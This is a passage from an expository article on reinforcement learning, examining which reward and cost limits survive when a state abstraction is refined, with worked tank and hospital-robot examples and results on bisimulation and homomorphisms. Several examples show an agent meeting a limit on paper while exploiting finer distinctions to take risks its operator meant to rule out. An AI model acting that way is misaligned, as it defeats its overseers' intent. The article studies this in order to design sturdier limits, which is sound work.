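# Which Reward and Constraint Properties Survive Refinement of a State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning

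## What is a state abstraction, and what would it mean for a limit to survive refining it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can in the long run. Most environments have too many states for an agent to learn about each one separately, so designers (or the agent itself) sort the states into groups and treat the members of a group alike. This grouping is called a state abstraction. Designers also place limits on what an agent may do, such as a cost budget, a forbidden region, a cap on reward or a bound on the probability of an accident. They have to write these limits in terms of some description of the world, and that description is usually coarse.

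An agent can run into trouble when it plans with a finer model than the one over which its limits were written or learned. This situation is common. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) builds a reduced model with finitely many states, applies the constraints there, and computes an approximately optimal policy. Learning algorithms often split their groups of states as they run. Abel (2020) surveys several in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*: McCallum's U-Tree uses statistical tests to find which factors of the state it can ignore, Moore's Parti-Game divides a continuous space more finely where the agent needs to explore further, and Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm grows a tree of distinctions as data comes in. Some people who think about the safety of advanced AI suspect that the limits on a system's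 goals will similarly stop working as its model of the world improves.

### Decision processes and budgets

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In Abel's version it has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Grouping states tends to break this assumption, and many of the problems with limits arise when it does.

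A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its discounted return on one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted return J(π).

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget. For a single cost function c and a budget d the requirement is

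J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where the expectation runs over everything that can happen when the agent follows π from the start. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same form, except that its cost C(s, a, s′) may also depend on the state in which the agent lands. This looks like a bookkeeping difference, but it makes a real one below. Some authors turn the inequality round: Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, work with auxiliary rewards whose value must reach a floor, and they call a policy η-feasible if it misses each floor by at most η.

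The budget limits only the average cost from the starting state. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy can stay within it by offsetting high-cost runs with low-cost ones, or high later costs with low early ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy may also respect the budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Gan and Mandal therefore study a stricter limit, which requires that after every history the agent can reach, the expected discounted cost from then on stays below a threshold attached to the current state.

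### Grouping states, and splitting the groups

A state abstraction is a function φ from fine states to a smaller set of coarse states. Abel's motivating example is a hallway, a grid N cells wide and M cells long with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best route, so φ can keep only the forward coordinate, which reduces N × M states to M. The fibre of a coarse state is the set of fine states that φ maps to it, so each fibre in the hallway is one row of cells. A coarse policy can run unchanged in the fine model as the lifted policy, under which the agent finds the coarse state for its current fine state and takes the action the coarse policy assigns to that coarse state.

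Cipollone and colleagues complain that there is no consensus on what "MDP abstraction" means, since authors use it for partitions of the states, subtasks, temporally extended actions and entire MDPs. For limits, the part that matters is the map on states.

Having grouped the states, a designer still needs transition probabilities and rewards for the groups. The standard recipe takes a weighted average over each fibre. Choose a weight w(s) for every fine state so that the weights within each fibre add up to 1; the coarse probability of moving from x to x′ under action a is then

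T_φ(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(s) · P(the next state lies in the fibre of x′ | s, a),

with the sum running over the fine states s in the fibre of x, and the coarse reward is the same kind of average. The map φ does not determine the weights. As Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise, one MDP and one abstraction therefore yield many possible coarse MDPs. The choice of weights stops mattering when all members of a fibre behave alike (bisimulation is the exact version of that condition), and it matters a good deal otherwise.

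Refining a state abstraction splits up states that it had grouped together. Vereecken and colleagues, adapting a definition from Li and co-authors' 2006 framework for state abstraction, call one abstraction finer than another if the coarser one also merges every pair of states that the finer one merges. Equivalently, a new abstraction ψ refines an old abstraction φ if merging ψ's abstract states with some function g recovers φ, so that φ(s) = g(ψ(s)) for every state s. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, define refinement by composing maps in this way for systems without probabilities. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses nested equivalence relations to define it for MDPs. In *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the groups are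 the leaves of a tree that the agent learns, and comparing the leaves of two abstract models determines whether one is finer than the other.

The merging map g also lets us carry a limit over to the new states. If f is any function on the old coarse states, such as a cost or a reward, its pullback is the function on the new states that applies g and then f. The pullback of a forbidden set is the set of all new states that g maps into it. Pulling back requires only g, with no further judgement or data, so it is always possible under refinement. If a new model lacks the old states altogether, g does not exist and the limit cannot be pulled back.

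### A tank with a valve

The running example is an invented one in which an agent tends a tank. On each run, the agent either cleans the tank's valve or skips the cleaning, then finds the tank half full, and then either fills it or leaves it. In the coarse model, "half full" is a single state, and filling from that state overflows the tank with probability 0.04. The limit is that the probability of overflow on a run may not exceed 0.05, so filling is allowed in the coarse model. In the notation above, overflow has cost 1, the budget d is 0.05, and γ can be 1 because a run lasts two steps.

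The finer model splits "half full" into two states, according to whether the valve is sound or sticking. With a sound valve, filling never overflows the tank and gives a reward of 1. A sticking valve shuts late and lets more through, so filling overflows with probability 0.4 and gives a reward of 3. When the agent cleans the valve, it is sound in 90% of runs and sticking in 10%. Averaging over this mix gives the coarse model's overflow probability, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and its reward for filling, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

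Now suppose the agent can skip the cleaning, and that skipping it raises the share of sticking valves to 50%. Filling then overflows with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, four times the limit. If q is the share of runs with a sticking valve and the agent always fills, the overflow probability is 0.4q and the average pay is 1 + 2q. The limit holds only while 0.4q ≤ 0.05, so q can be at most 12.5%.

| Share of runs with a sticking valve | Probability of overflow | Average pay for filling |
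|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 12.5% | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 3 |

In the coarse model the agent has no reason to skip the cleaning, since either way it reaches "half full", earns a reward of 1.2 and overflows with probability 0.04. In the finer model, skipping raises the reward from 1.2 to 2. The refinement therefore reveals a risk that the average concealed and gives a reward-maximising agent an incentive to take that risk.

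The difficulty arises because the weights 0.9 and 0.1 depend on the agent's past behaviour as much as on the tank. In *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022), the weight of a fine state is how often a given policy visits it divided by how often that policy visits the whole fibre. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes a fixed weighting from a belief distribution whose weights depend on the policy and on time. The weights may also have to differ between actions. If an agent fills only when it sees that the valve is sticking, the sticking valve has weight 1 among its fillings. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) compares the plain weighted average, which uses the same weights for every action and gives the tank's 0.04, with "abstract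 robust MDPs", which allow separate weights for each action and can therefore approximate the original better.

Vereecken and colleagues give a deterministic example of the same problem. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. An abstraction merges 2a and 2b. Taking action a in the merged state then always leads to state 3 if the agent took a before, and never does if it took b. Any single probability that a designer puts in the coarse model is therefore wrong for at least one of the two histories. Cipollone and colleagues address this by conditioning the coarse model on both the previous and current coarse states. That would fix the tank's coarse model if "valve cleaned" and "cleaning skipped" were separate coarse states, because the model could then use two overflow figures, 0.04 and 0.2, instead of one. It would not help if the coarse description left out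 the valve's history.

### Four senses of "survive"

People who ask whether a limit survives a better model can mean quite different things, and the tank gives different answers to them.

In the weakest sense, a limit survives if it is still defined, meaning that the finer model contains everything needed to work out whether a policy meets it. This holds almost automatically under refinement, because the cost can be pulled back to the finer model. The finer model may have two overflow states, one for each condition of the valve, and the pulled-back cost is 1 for entering either. The rule "overflow with probability at most 0.05" therefore keeps its meaning, and an agent can enforce it. For instance, after skipping the cleaning, it could always fill when the valve is sound and fill a quarter of the time when it sticks, which gives an overflow probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. It can do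 better by skipping the cleaning on only one run in sixteen and then always filling. This makes the valve stick on exactly 12.5% of runs and gives an average reward of 1.25, the most any policy can earn within the limit.

How well this works depends on which cost function the designer pulls back. If the cost attaches to landing in an overflow state, as the form C(s, a, s′) permits, the pullback tracks actual overflows. If the designer instead recorded the cost in the form c(s, a), with an expected cost of 0.04 for filling from "half full", the pullback assigns 0.04 to filling whether the valve is sound or sticking. The agent can then raise the sticking share to 50% and flood the floor on one run in five while the computed J_c stays at 0.04. Both cost functions are well defined in the finer model, and they agree in the coarse one.

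A second possible requirement is that the old policy, lifted to the finer model, still meets the limit. In the tank example it does, because cleaning the valve and then filling overflows with probability 0.04 in both models. The probability is unchanged because 90/10 is the mix this policy produces.

Even this modest guarantee depends on the form of the limit. Suppose a limit of the kind Gan and Mandal propose has a threshold of 0.05 for every state. In the coarse model, an agent that has cleaned the valve and reached "half full" has an expected future cost of 0.04, which is within the limit. In the finer model, the same agent can see on one run in ten that the valve is sticking, and the expected cost of filling is then 0.4. The same policy now breaks the same limit because the finer model distinguishes histories that the coarse one grouped together.

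Splitting states can also help the agent. In an example from Gan and Mandal, a run starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃, where action b gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The expected cost must not exceed 0 from s₁ onward, or 1 from s₂ or s₃ onward. An agent that chooses actions from the current state alone can never take b, so it gets no reward. If the agent also remembers where it started, which amounts to splitting s₃ in two, it can take b on runs from s₂ and get an expected reward of γ/2 without breaking any limit.

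A far more demanding requirement is that every policy the finer model allows gets the same verdict as before. To check this, we describe a fine policy by how often it takes each action in each coarse state, compute the coarse model's figure for that behaviour, and compare it with the true figure in the finer model. The tank example fails this test, because skipping the cleaning and then filling has a coarse figure of 0.04, within the limit of 0.05, but a true figure of 0.2. The conclusion that filling is allowed was about one mix of valves, and it does not extend to policies that change the mix. The verdict can also stay the same when the coarse figure is badly off. An agent that cleans the valve and then fills only when the valve sticks has a coarse figure of 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 and a true figure of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is ten times as high but still under 0.05.

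Piribauer and Zschuppe find a similar asymmetry in models without probabilities. In their coarse models, a transition exists between two groups whenever it exists between some of their members, so the coarse model contains every run of the original system and perhaps some spurious ones. If all runs of such a model have a property, so do all runs of every refinement. But a claim that some suitable run exists can fail on refinement. They describe a counter that moves up or down by 1 at each step, for which a coarse model contains a three-step path to zero and a finer model does not. A prohibition checked in this kind of model is therefore much more reliable under refinement than a permission or an average like the tank's 0.04.

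The last question is whether the limit still serves its purpose. The mathematics can't settle this, because an MDP doesn't include the reason someone chose 0.05. The operator may have chosen it because the floor drain can cope with an overflow on one run in twenty. In that case the purpose survives as long as the agent keeps real overflows within the limit, and a refined policy that uses the full 5% is as good as the old one. But if the operator chose 0.05 because nobody could tell which valves were bad, they may never have meant to allow filling through a valve that was visibly sticking. An agent that uses sticking valves for 12.5% of fillings then obeys the limit, but on one run in eight it knowingly does what the operator meant to rule out. The version of the limit that counts a flat 0.04 for every filling is worse, because it gives every policy in the finer model the same result as the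 coarse model did, even if the tank overflows on two runs out of five.

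## Which abstractions preserve rewards and limits exactly?

The tank's coarse figures depend on the weights because a sound valve and a sticking one respond differently to the same action. Bisimulation and MDP homomorphism both define exactly when the states in a fibre respond alike. Bisimulation compares states action by action, and an MDP homomorphism also allows the names of the actions to differ between states.

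### Matching states, with the costs included

Givan, Dean and Greig gave the usual definition of bisimulation for MDPs in 2003. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, restate it. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two related states s₁ and s₂ satisfy, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

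P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every equivalence class C,

where P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state lies in C. The second condition concerns classes, so related states may lead to different places as long as those places are themselves related. The same authors give the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes nothing relevant to the task, so a bisimulation can track where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the walls.

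The definition contains no costs. Suppose the kitchen's owner adds a limit on splashing silk wallpaper. A kitchen papered in silk and a painted one still satisfy both conditions, yet vigorous scrubbing incurs a cost in one and none in the other. An abstraction that is to carry limits therefore needs a further condition:

cᵢ(s₁, a) = cᵢ(s₂, a) for every cost function cᵢ.

If a cost C(s, a, s′) depends on the next state s′, it must depend only on the class of s, the action a and the class of s′. Equal expected costs for each action across states in the same class would be enough to preserve a limit on the expected total cost, but not a limit on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold.

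A bisimulation gives the same coarse MDP whatever weights the designer picks, because the states it groups together have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group, and averaging equal numbers gives the same result under any weights. The working and sticking valves are not bisimilar, but two tanks that differ only in paint colour would be.

### Renaming the actions

Bisimulation requires the same action to have the same effect in both states, which rules out some obvious symmetries. Imagine two control panels for the tank, one the mirror image of the other, so that the left lever fills at the first panel and the right lever fills at the second. Standing at one panel is not bisimilar to standing at the other. Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphism covers such cases. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, define it as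 a map φ from fine to coarse states together with a map α_s for each state s, which translates fine actions into coarse ones. With the cost condition added, the requirements for every state s, action a and coarse state x′ are

R̄(φ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a),

T̄(x′ | φ(s), α_s(a)) = P(the next state lies in the fibre of x′ | s, a),

c̄ᵢ(φ(s), α_s(a)) = cᵢ(s, a),

where bars mark the coarse model's functions. The maps must also be onto, so that every coarse action is available in every fine state. If each α_s leaves the actions as they are, these conditions reduce to bisimulation.

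To lift a coarse policy to the fine model, the agent in state s draws a coarse action u from the coarse policy at φ(s), then picks uniformly at random among the fine actions that α_s translates to u. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* that, for finite MDPs, the lifted policy has the same value in s as the coarse policy has in φ(s). They extend the result to continuous states and actions for deterministic policies.

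That theorem covers agents that act on the coarse description. An agent with a finer model can base its actions on distinctions the coarse model lacks, and whoever sets a limit needs to know whether that agent's policy can reach returns or costs that no coarse policy can.

### Every fine policy has a coarse counterpart

If a homomorphism maps a finite fine model onto a coarse one, then for any fine policy π, some coarse policy π̄ gives every coarse history the same probability as π does. This holds even if π randomises and depends on everything that has happened so far in the run. Each fine history H = (s₀, a₀, …, s_t) has a coarse image K = (x₀, u₀, …, x_t), where xᵢ is the coarse state of sᵢ and uᵢ is the translation of aᵢ.

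To construct π̄, take the prediction of an observer who watches π but sees only the coarse history:

π̄(u | K) = Pr_π(the next action translates to u | the coarse history so far is K).

Where K has probability zero, any choice will do. The proof is by induction on the length of the history. At the start the two agree, because the coarse model begins in x with the total starting probability of its fibre. Now suppose they agree on K, which ends in the coarse state x. Under π, the probability that K occurs and that u and then x′ follow is

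Σ Pr_π(H) · π(a | H) · P(fibre of x′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the fine histories H with image K, s is the last state of H, and a runs over the actions that translate to u in s. By the homomorphism condition, the last factor equals T̄(x′ | x, u) in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

T̄(x′ | x, u) · Σ Pr_π(H) · π(a | H) = T̄(x′ | x, u) · Pr_π(K) · π̄(u | K).

Since Pr_π(K) equals the probability that π̄ gives K, the right-hand side is the probability of the longer history under π̄ in the coarse model. This completes the induction. The proof fails for the tank because the last factor is 0 for a sound valve and 0.4 for a sticking one, so we can't factor it out of the sum.

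The reward at each step is R(s, a) = R̄(x, u), which depends only on the coarse history, and the same is true of each cost. So π and π̄ give the sequence of rewards and costs the same distribution. They therefore have the same expected return, the same expected costs, and the same probability that the total cost exceeds any given threshold. Conversely, by the same induction, every coarse policy lifts to a fine one with the same distribution over coarse histories. The two models therefore have the same achievable combinations of return and cost, and the same highest return within a budget.

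The coarse counterpart π̄ may need randomness and memory even if π uses neither. Suppose half the tanks are red and half are blue, colour has no effect on transitions, rewards or costs, and π fills only the red tanks. Then π̄ fills a tank with probability ½ on the first visit and must repeat that choice if the agent returns to the same tank later in the run. The memory is unnecessary when the constraint is a budget on expected discounted cost. A policy that takes u in x with a fixed probability, equal to the discounted share of visits to x on which π̄ takes u, visits each pair (x, u) with the same discounted frequency as π̄, so it has the same return and cost.

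Memory does matter for the stricter limits of Gan and Mandal, which cap the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. Under exact matching, these limits also give the same optimum in both models if the threshold is the same throughout each fibre. If π meets them, so does π̄, because the future cost of π̄ after K is an average of the future costs of π after the fine histories that map to K. If a coarse policy meets them, so does its lifted version, whose future cost depends only on K. But a fine policy can break a limit that its coarse counterpart meets. Suppose that filling overflows with probability 0.08 whatever the colour, and that the threshold is 0.05. A policy that fills only red tanks has a future cost of 0.08 once the agent sees red, while its coarse counterpart fills half the time and has a future cost of 0.04.

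The theorem also covers refinement in stages. Suppose a limit is defined on a coarse model that is exact, in the sense of bisimulation, for the finest description of the environment. An agent later adopts an intermediate model, and a map g sends each of its states to a coarse state. The intermediate model may be crude, with arbitrary weights in its averages. Under a given action, its probability of moving from state y to the set of states that g sends to x′ is a weighted average over the finest states grouped into y. Each of those finest states moves into the group represented by x′ with the probability that the coarse model gives for moving from g(y) to x′, so the average equals that probability too. The same argument works for rewards and costs. The coarse model is therefore an exact abstraction of the intermediate one, and the agent can achieve the same returns and costs with either.

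A designer can't confirm this from the coarse model alone, because bisimulation relates states of the finest description. Splitting "half full" into one state for sound valves and one for sticking valves gives an exact model of the tank if all sticking valves are alike. But if the tank overflows with probability 0.2 when rust makes the valve stick and 0.6 when grit does, an even mix of the two still gives 0.4, and the agent can again benefit by changing the mix.

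### Where the match fails

The conditions enter the proof at different points, so the consequences of dropping them differ.

An action with no coarse translation stops the construction, because π̄ has no action to take where π uses the new one. Suppose the agent's finer model includes a bypass pipe, which fills the tank without overflow and yields 2. The coarse model's best return within the limit was 1.2, and the agent can now get 2. When refinement adds actions like this, the coarse optimum is only a lower bound on the fine one. Whether the limit still applies depends on its form. A cost on overflow still applies to a tank filled through the bypass, but a list of forbidden coarse actions does not cover the bypass. Conversely, if some fine state lacks an action that the coarse model offers, the lifted policy has no action to take in that state, and the coarse optimum may be unattainable.

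If only the cost varies within a fibre, the induction still holds because it uses only transitions. Both models still agree on the distribution of coarse histories and on the return. The last step, which equates their values of J_c, fails because the cost is no longer a function of the coarse history, and the coarse model's J_c again depends on the weights.

### Coarser groupings, from models to optimal policies

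Planners often want fewer states than bisimulation allows, and will accept a grouping that preserves less. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the known kinds of grouping in a chain. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* calls theirs an exhaustive list of earlier proposals. The chain uses the value Q^π(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards, and Q*(s, a), the same quantity with the best possible behaviour afterwards. From finest to coarsest, the levels are:

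- Model-irrelevance: merged states have the same rewards, and the same probabilities of moving to each coarse state, for every action. This is bisimulation on rewards.
- Q^π-irrelevance: merged states have the same Q^π(s, a) for every action a and every policy π. The policies have to be ones that treat merged states alike, or model-irrelevance would not imply this level.
- Q*-irrelevance: merged states have the same Q*(s, a) for every action.
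- a*-irrelevance: merged states share an optimal action, and that action has the same value in all of them.
- π*-irrelevance (policy-irrelevance): merged states share an optimal action, whose value may differ between them.

Each level implies the next. Model-irrelevance implies equal Q^π by the value theorem for lifted policies. Equal Q^π implies equal Q* by an argument from policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, switches every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing improves. If the first policy treats merged states alike, every later policy does too, because merged states have equal values. The last policy is optimal, so merged states have the same Q*. The last two implications follow directly from the definitions.

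If an abstraction satisfies a*-irrelevance or a stricter condition, planning in the coarse model gives the true optimal values, whatever weights the designer used. The coarse value of taking a in x, computed with the true optimal values for the next states, is the weighted average of Q*(s, a) over the fibre. That average never exceeds the optimal value that the fibre's states share, and it equals that value for their shared optimal action. The true optimal values therefore solve the coarse model's optimality equation. If every weight is positive, the optimal coarse policy is also optimal in the fine model.

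Policy-irrelevance does not guarantee that solving the coarse model gives an optimal policy, even though the coarse states can express one. Suppose that from the start state, action a leads to a state with value 10, while action b gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0. Each of the two later states has only one available action, so merging them is policy-irrelevant. With equal weights, the merged state has value 5, so without discounting the coarse model values a at 5 and b at 6. The planner picks b and gets 1 instead of 10.

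The whole chain concerns rewards, so even its finest abstraction can't guarantee that a limit is preserved. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital. From the depot it can turn left through a ward or right through a store room, and the delivery earns a reward of 10 either way. Passing through the ward disturbs patients, which has a cost of 1. The robot can also stay and sort mail, for a reward of 4 and no cost. A run ends after the delivery or the sorting, there is no discounting, and the expected cost may be at most 0.2. The ward and the store room have the same rewards and the same (empty) futures, so under model-irrelevance a designer can merge them into a single state, "corridor". If the two are weighted equally, the corridor has a cost of 0.5.

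| Policy | Return | Cost in the coarse model | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always turn right | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always sort mail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left on 40% of runs, otherwise sort mail | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the coarse model, the budget allows the robot to take the corridor on only 40% of runs, which gives a return of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. That model doesn't distinguish left from right, so the planner may well choose left, and the robot then uses twice its budget. In the fine model, the robot could turn right every time, collect 10 and disturb nobody. The coarse model errs in the other direction if its weights come from a robot that always turned right. It then gives the corridor a cost of 0 and allows the robot to turn left on every run, for a true cost of five times the budget.

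Matching the cost of the optimal policy as well is not enough. Suppose the robot can go fast or slow in either corridor. Going fast earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1 in both. Going slow earns 6, at a cost of 1 in the ward and 0 in the store room. The merged states have the same Q* for both speeds, and the best unconstrained choice, going fast, has the same cost in each. With a budget of 0, the fine optimum is to go slowly through the store room for a return of 6. The coarse model with equal weights assigns going slow a cost of 0.5, so the robot stays in the depot and earns 4. A budget matters only when it forces the agent off the unconstrained optimum, and Q*-irrelevance puts no condition on the costs of the actions the agent takes instead.

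Q^π-irrelevance preserves the highest return achievable within the budget if the designer also applies it to costs and the agent can choose among policies at random. Suppose merged states have the same return value and the same cost value for each action under every coarse policy, meaning one that treats merged states alike. They then also have the same value for any combination αR − βc, so policy iteration finds a coarse policy that is optimal for that combination. The pairs of return and cost achievable by policies on the original states form a convex polygon, and each corner is the unique best point for some such combination. Coarse policies therefore reach every corner, and an agent that picks one of them at random at the start of each run can reach every point in between.

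States with equal values can still differ in their rewards at individual steps. Value equivalence merges two states whenever they have the same value under a given policy. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can happen because differences in immediate rewards and in futures cancel out. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 1 now has the same value as one that gives nothing now and about 1.11 at the next step. If each state offers only one action, merging these two even satisfies Q^π-irrelevance. A cap of 1 on each reward, however, holds on the path from the first state but not on the path from the second.

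### Carrying a property between the two models

Zhang and colleagues treat values, safety and bisimulation as instances of one construction. They use category theory, but the ideas can be stated in terms of MDPs. A property is a function h that assigns each state a value from an ordered set, such as true or false for safety, or a number for an expected return. Properties of pairs of states, such as bisimulation or a distance, work in the same way. A one-step rule T takes h and computes a value for each state from the observation there and the distribution of the next state. For safety, T(h) is true in s if the observation in s is safe and h is true of the next state with probability 1. For returns, T(h) in s is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of h in the next state.

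h is called a behavioural structure if h = T(h), or if h lies at or below T(h) in the ordering. With false ranked below true, a safety property h that lies at or below T(h) is an invariant, meaning a set of states that all give safe observations and that the system never leaves once inside. With the rule for returns, the value function is the h that satisfies h = T(h).

Two operations move a property along an abstraction φ. Pullback carries a coarse property to the fine states, just as it carries a limit. Pushforward gives each coarse state the highest-ranked value among its members. For true-or-false properties, this makes a coarse state "safe" if any member is safe. For numbers between 0 and infinity, Zhang and colleagues rank smaller numbers higher, so pushforward gives a coarse state the lowest cost among its members.

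Their theorems require φ to be a homomorphism that leaves actions unchanged, which they prove is equivalent to model-irrelevance with observations in place of rewards. Their "safe verification" theorem says that if φ is also onto and the pullback of a coarse property is a behavioural structure in the fine system, then the coarse property is a behavioural structure in the coarse system. Their "safe construction" theorem says that if a fine property is a behavioural structure, so is its pushforward. Both theorems transfer results from the fine system to the coarse one. The name "safe verification" could wrongly suggest that a property checked in the coarse system can be relied on in the fine one, which is what a limit needs when an agent refines its model.

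The paper's appendix does contain that direction, under the extra condition that applying the one-step rule and pulling back give the same result in either order. The rules for safety and returns meet it. For safety, a direct proof takes a few lines. Let G be a set of coarse states, each with a safe observation, such that from any of them the next coarse state lies in G with probability 1. Take any fine state s whose coarse state φ(s) is in G. The homomorphism preserves observations, so the observation in s is safe. The probability that the next fine state falls in some fibre of G is

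Σ P(fibre of x′ | s) = Σ T̄(x′ | φ(s)) = 1,

with both sums over the coarse states x′ in G. The next fine state therefore also belongs to G's pullback, and by induction the fine system never leaves it. If G has this property for every action in some permitted list, the argument covers any fine policy that keeps to the list, including one that uses details the coarse model lacks. An invariant that someone has proved in an exact coarse model thus holds in the fine one.

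The pushforward's "some member" rule labels a coarse state safe if any of its members is safe, so it can overstate safety, although Zhang and colleagues describe the operation as conservative. Applied to the tank, it would label "half full" as safe to fill because one of its two members, the sound valve, is safe. Their theorem doesn't apply there, since merging the valves is not a homomorphism. Under a homomorphism, every member of a coarse state labelled safe is in fact safe, because the pushforward of an invariant is an invariant of the coarse system and, by the direct proof, its pullback is an invariant of the fine one.

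"Safe" here refers only to what the observations record. Suppose the blue tanks belong to a neighbour and must be left alone. If the observations omit colour, red and blue tanks merge into one state. The pushforward of "not blue" holds in that state because the red tanks satisfy it, so the rule no longer protects the blue tanks. Adding ownership to the observations keeps the tanks separate, as the added cost condition does in bisimulation.

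The same framework covers limits on running totals, such as "no more than three overflows a week". Checking such a limit requires a counter as well as the current state. The appendix describes how to attach a memory that is updated from each observation, such as one for budget accounting, and how a homomorphism of the original systems extends to the systems with memory. The counter then has the same value in the coarse and fine models throughout a run, provided that the observations include overflows. Zhang and colleagues cover only exact homomorphisms and leave approximate ones to future work. Exact matches are rare outside constructed examples, and learned encoders at best approximate them.

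### Which property survives which abstraction

The table below applies these results to five properties. The reward cap forbids any single reward above a given amount. R(s, a) is often the mean of a random reward, and matching rewards then preserves the cap only for the mean. "Threshold attainable" means that some policy reaches the return a satisficing agent would accept as good enough. A forbidden set is a cost budget of zero with a cost of 1 for each visit to a forbidden state, since a cost that can't be negative has an expected value of zero only if it is almost surely zero. "Kept" means that a coarse model built from the abstraction gives the right answer whatever weights the designer chose. In the last three columns, the abstraction matches rewards only.

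| Property | Bisimulation or homomorphism, costs matched | Bisimulation or homomorphism, rewards only | Q^π-irrelevance | Q*- or a*-irrelevance | π*-irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cap | Kept | Kept | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Ranking of policies by return | Kept | Kept | Kept for policies that treat merged states alike | Best return kept; other policies can change places | Can fail, even for the best policy |
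| Threshold attainable | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can fail |
| Cost budget | Kept | Can fail | Can fail, unless cost values match too | Can fail | Can fail |
| Forbidden set | Kept | Can fail | Can fail, unless cost values match too | Can fail | Can fail |

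## How much of a limit survives when the coarse model is only nearly right?

Exact matches are rare, and tiny changes in the model can break them. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows this with a model of four states and one action. Two of the states, s and t, each lead with some probability to a third state that gives a reward, and s and t are bisimilar only if those two probabilities are equal. If one is 0.5 and the other 0.5001, bisimulation separates the states, however small the reward. Designers usually estimate such probabilities from data, so a new batch of data can separate states that the last batch merged. A guarantee that requires exact matching then no longer applies, even though the model has barely changed. A more useful guarantee would bound how far a limit can shift when the match is slightly off.

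### A distance between states

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of bisimulation with a distance d(s, s′) between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar, and it changes smoothly as rewards and probabilities change. With rewards between 0 and 1, it satisfies

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T · K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ],

where c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to at most 1. The authors call c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ a natural choice. K_d is the Kantorovich distance, the cheapest way of turning one probability distribution into the other when moving a unit of probability between two states costs the distance d between them. Sending probability to a nearly identical state therefore counts for little.

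The definition is recursive because K_d depends on d. To compute d, we start with d = 0 everywhere and repeatedly apply the right-hand side. After n rounds the error is at most c_Tⁿ, so with c_T = 0.99, getting within 0.01 takes about 460 rounds.

A cost can replace the reward in the definition. In the tank, let the cost be 1 in an overflow state and 0 elsewhere, and let a run end after an overflow or a safe fill. The overflow state and the safe end state are then 1 − γ apart. Filling through a sound valve always leads to the safe end state, while filling through a sticking valve leads to overflow with probability 0.4. Turning one distribution into the other moves probability 0.4 over a distance of 1 − γ, so the two valve states are 0.4γ(1 − γ) apart. Dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.4γ, the gap between the expected discounted costs of filling from the two states. In general, with these weights,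 the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, s′)/(1 − γ).

Even if the coarse and detailed models have similar optimal values, the agent may exceed its budget, as in the hospital corridor example. Guaranteeing the limit requires a bound on the cost of whichever policy the agent runs.

### Merging states that nearly agree

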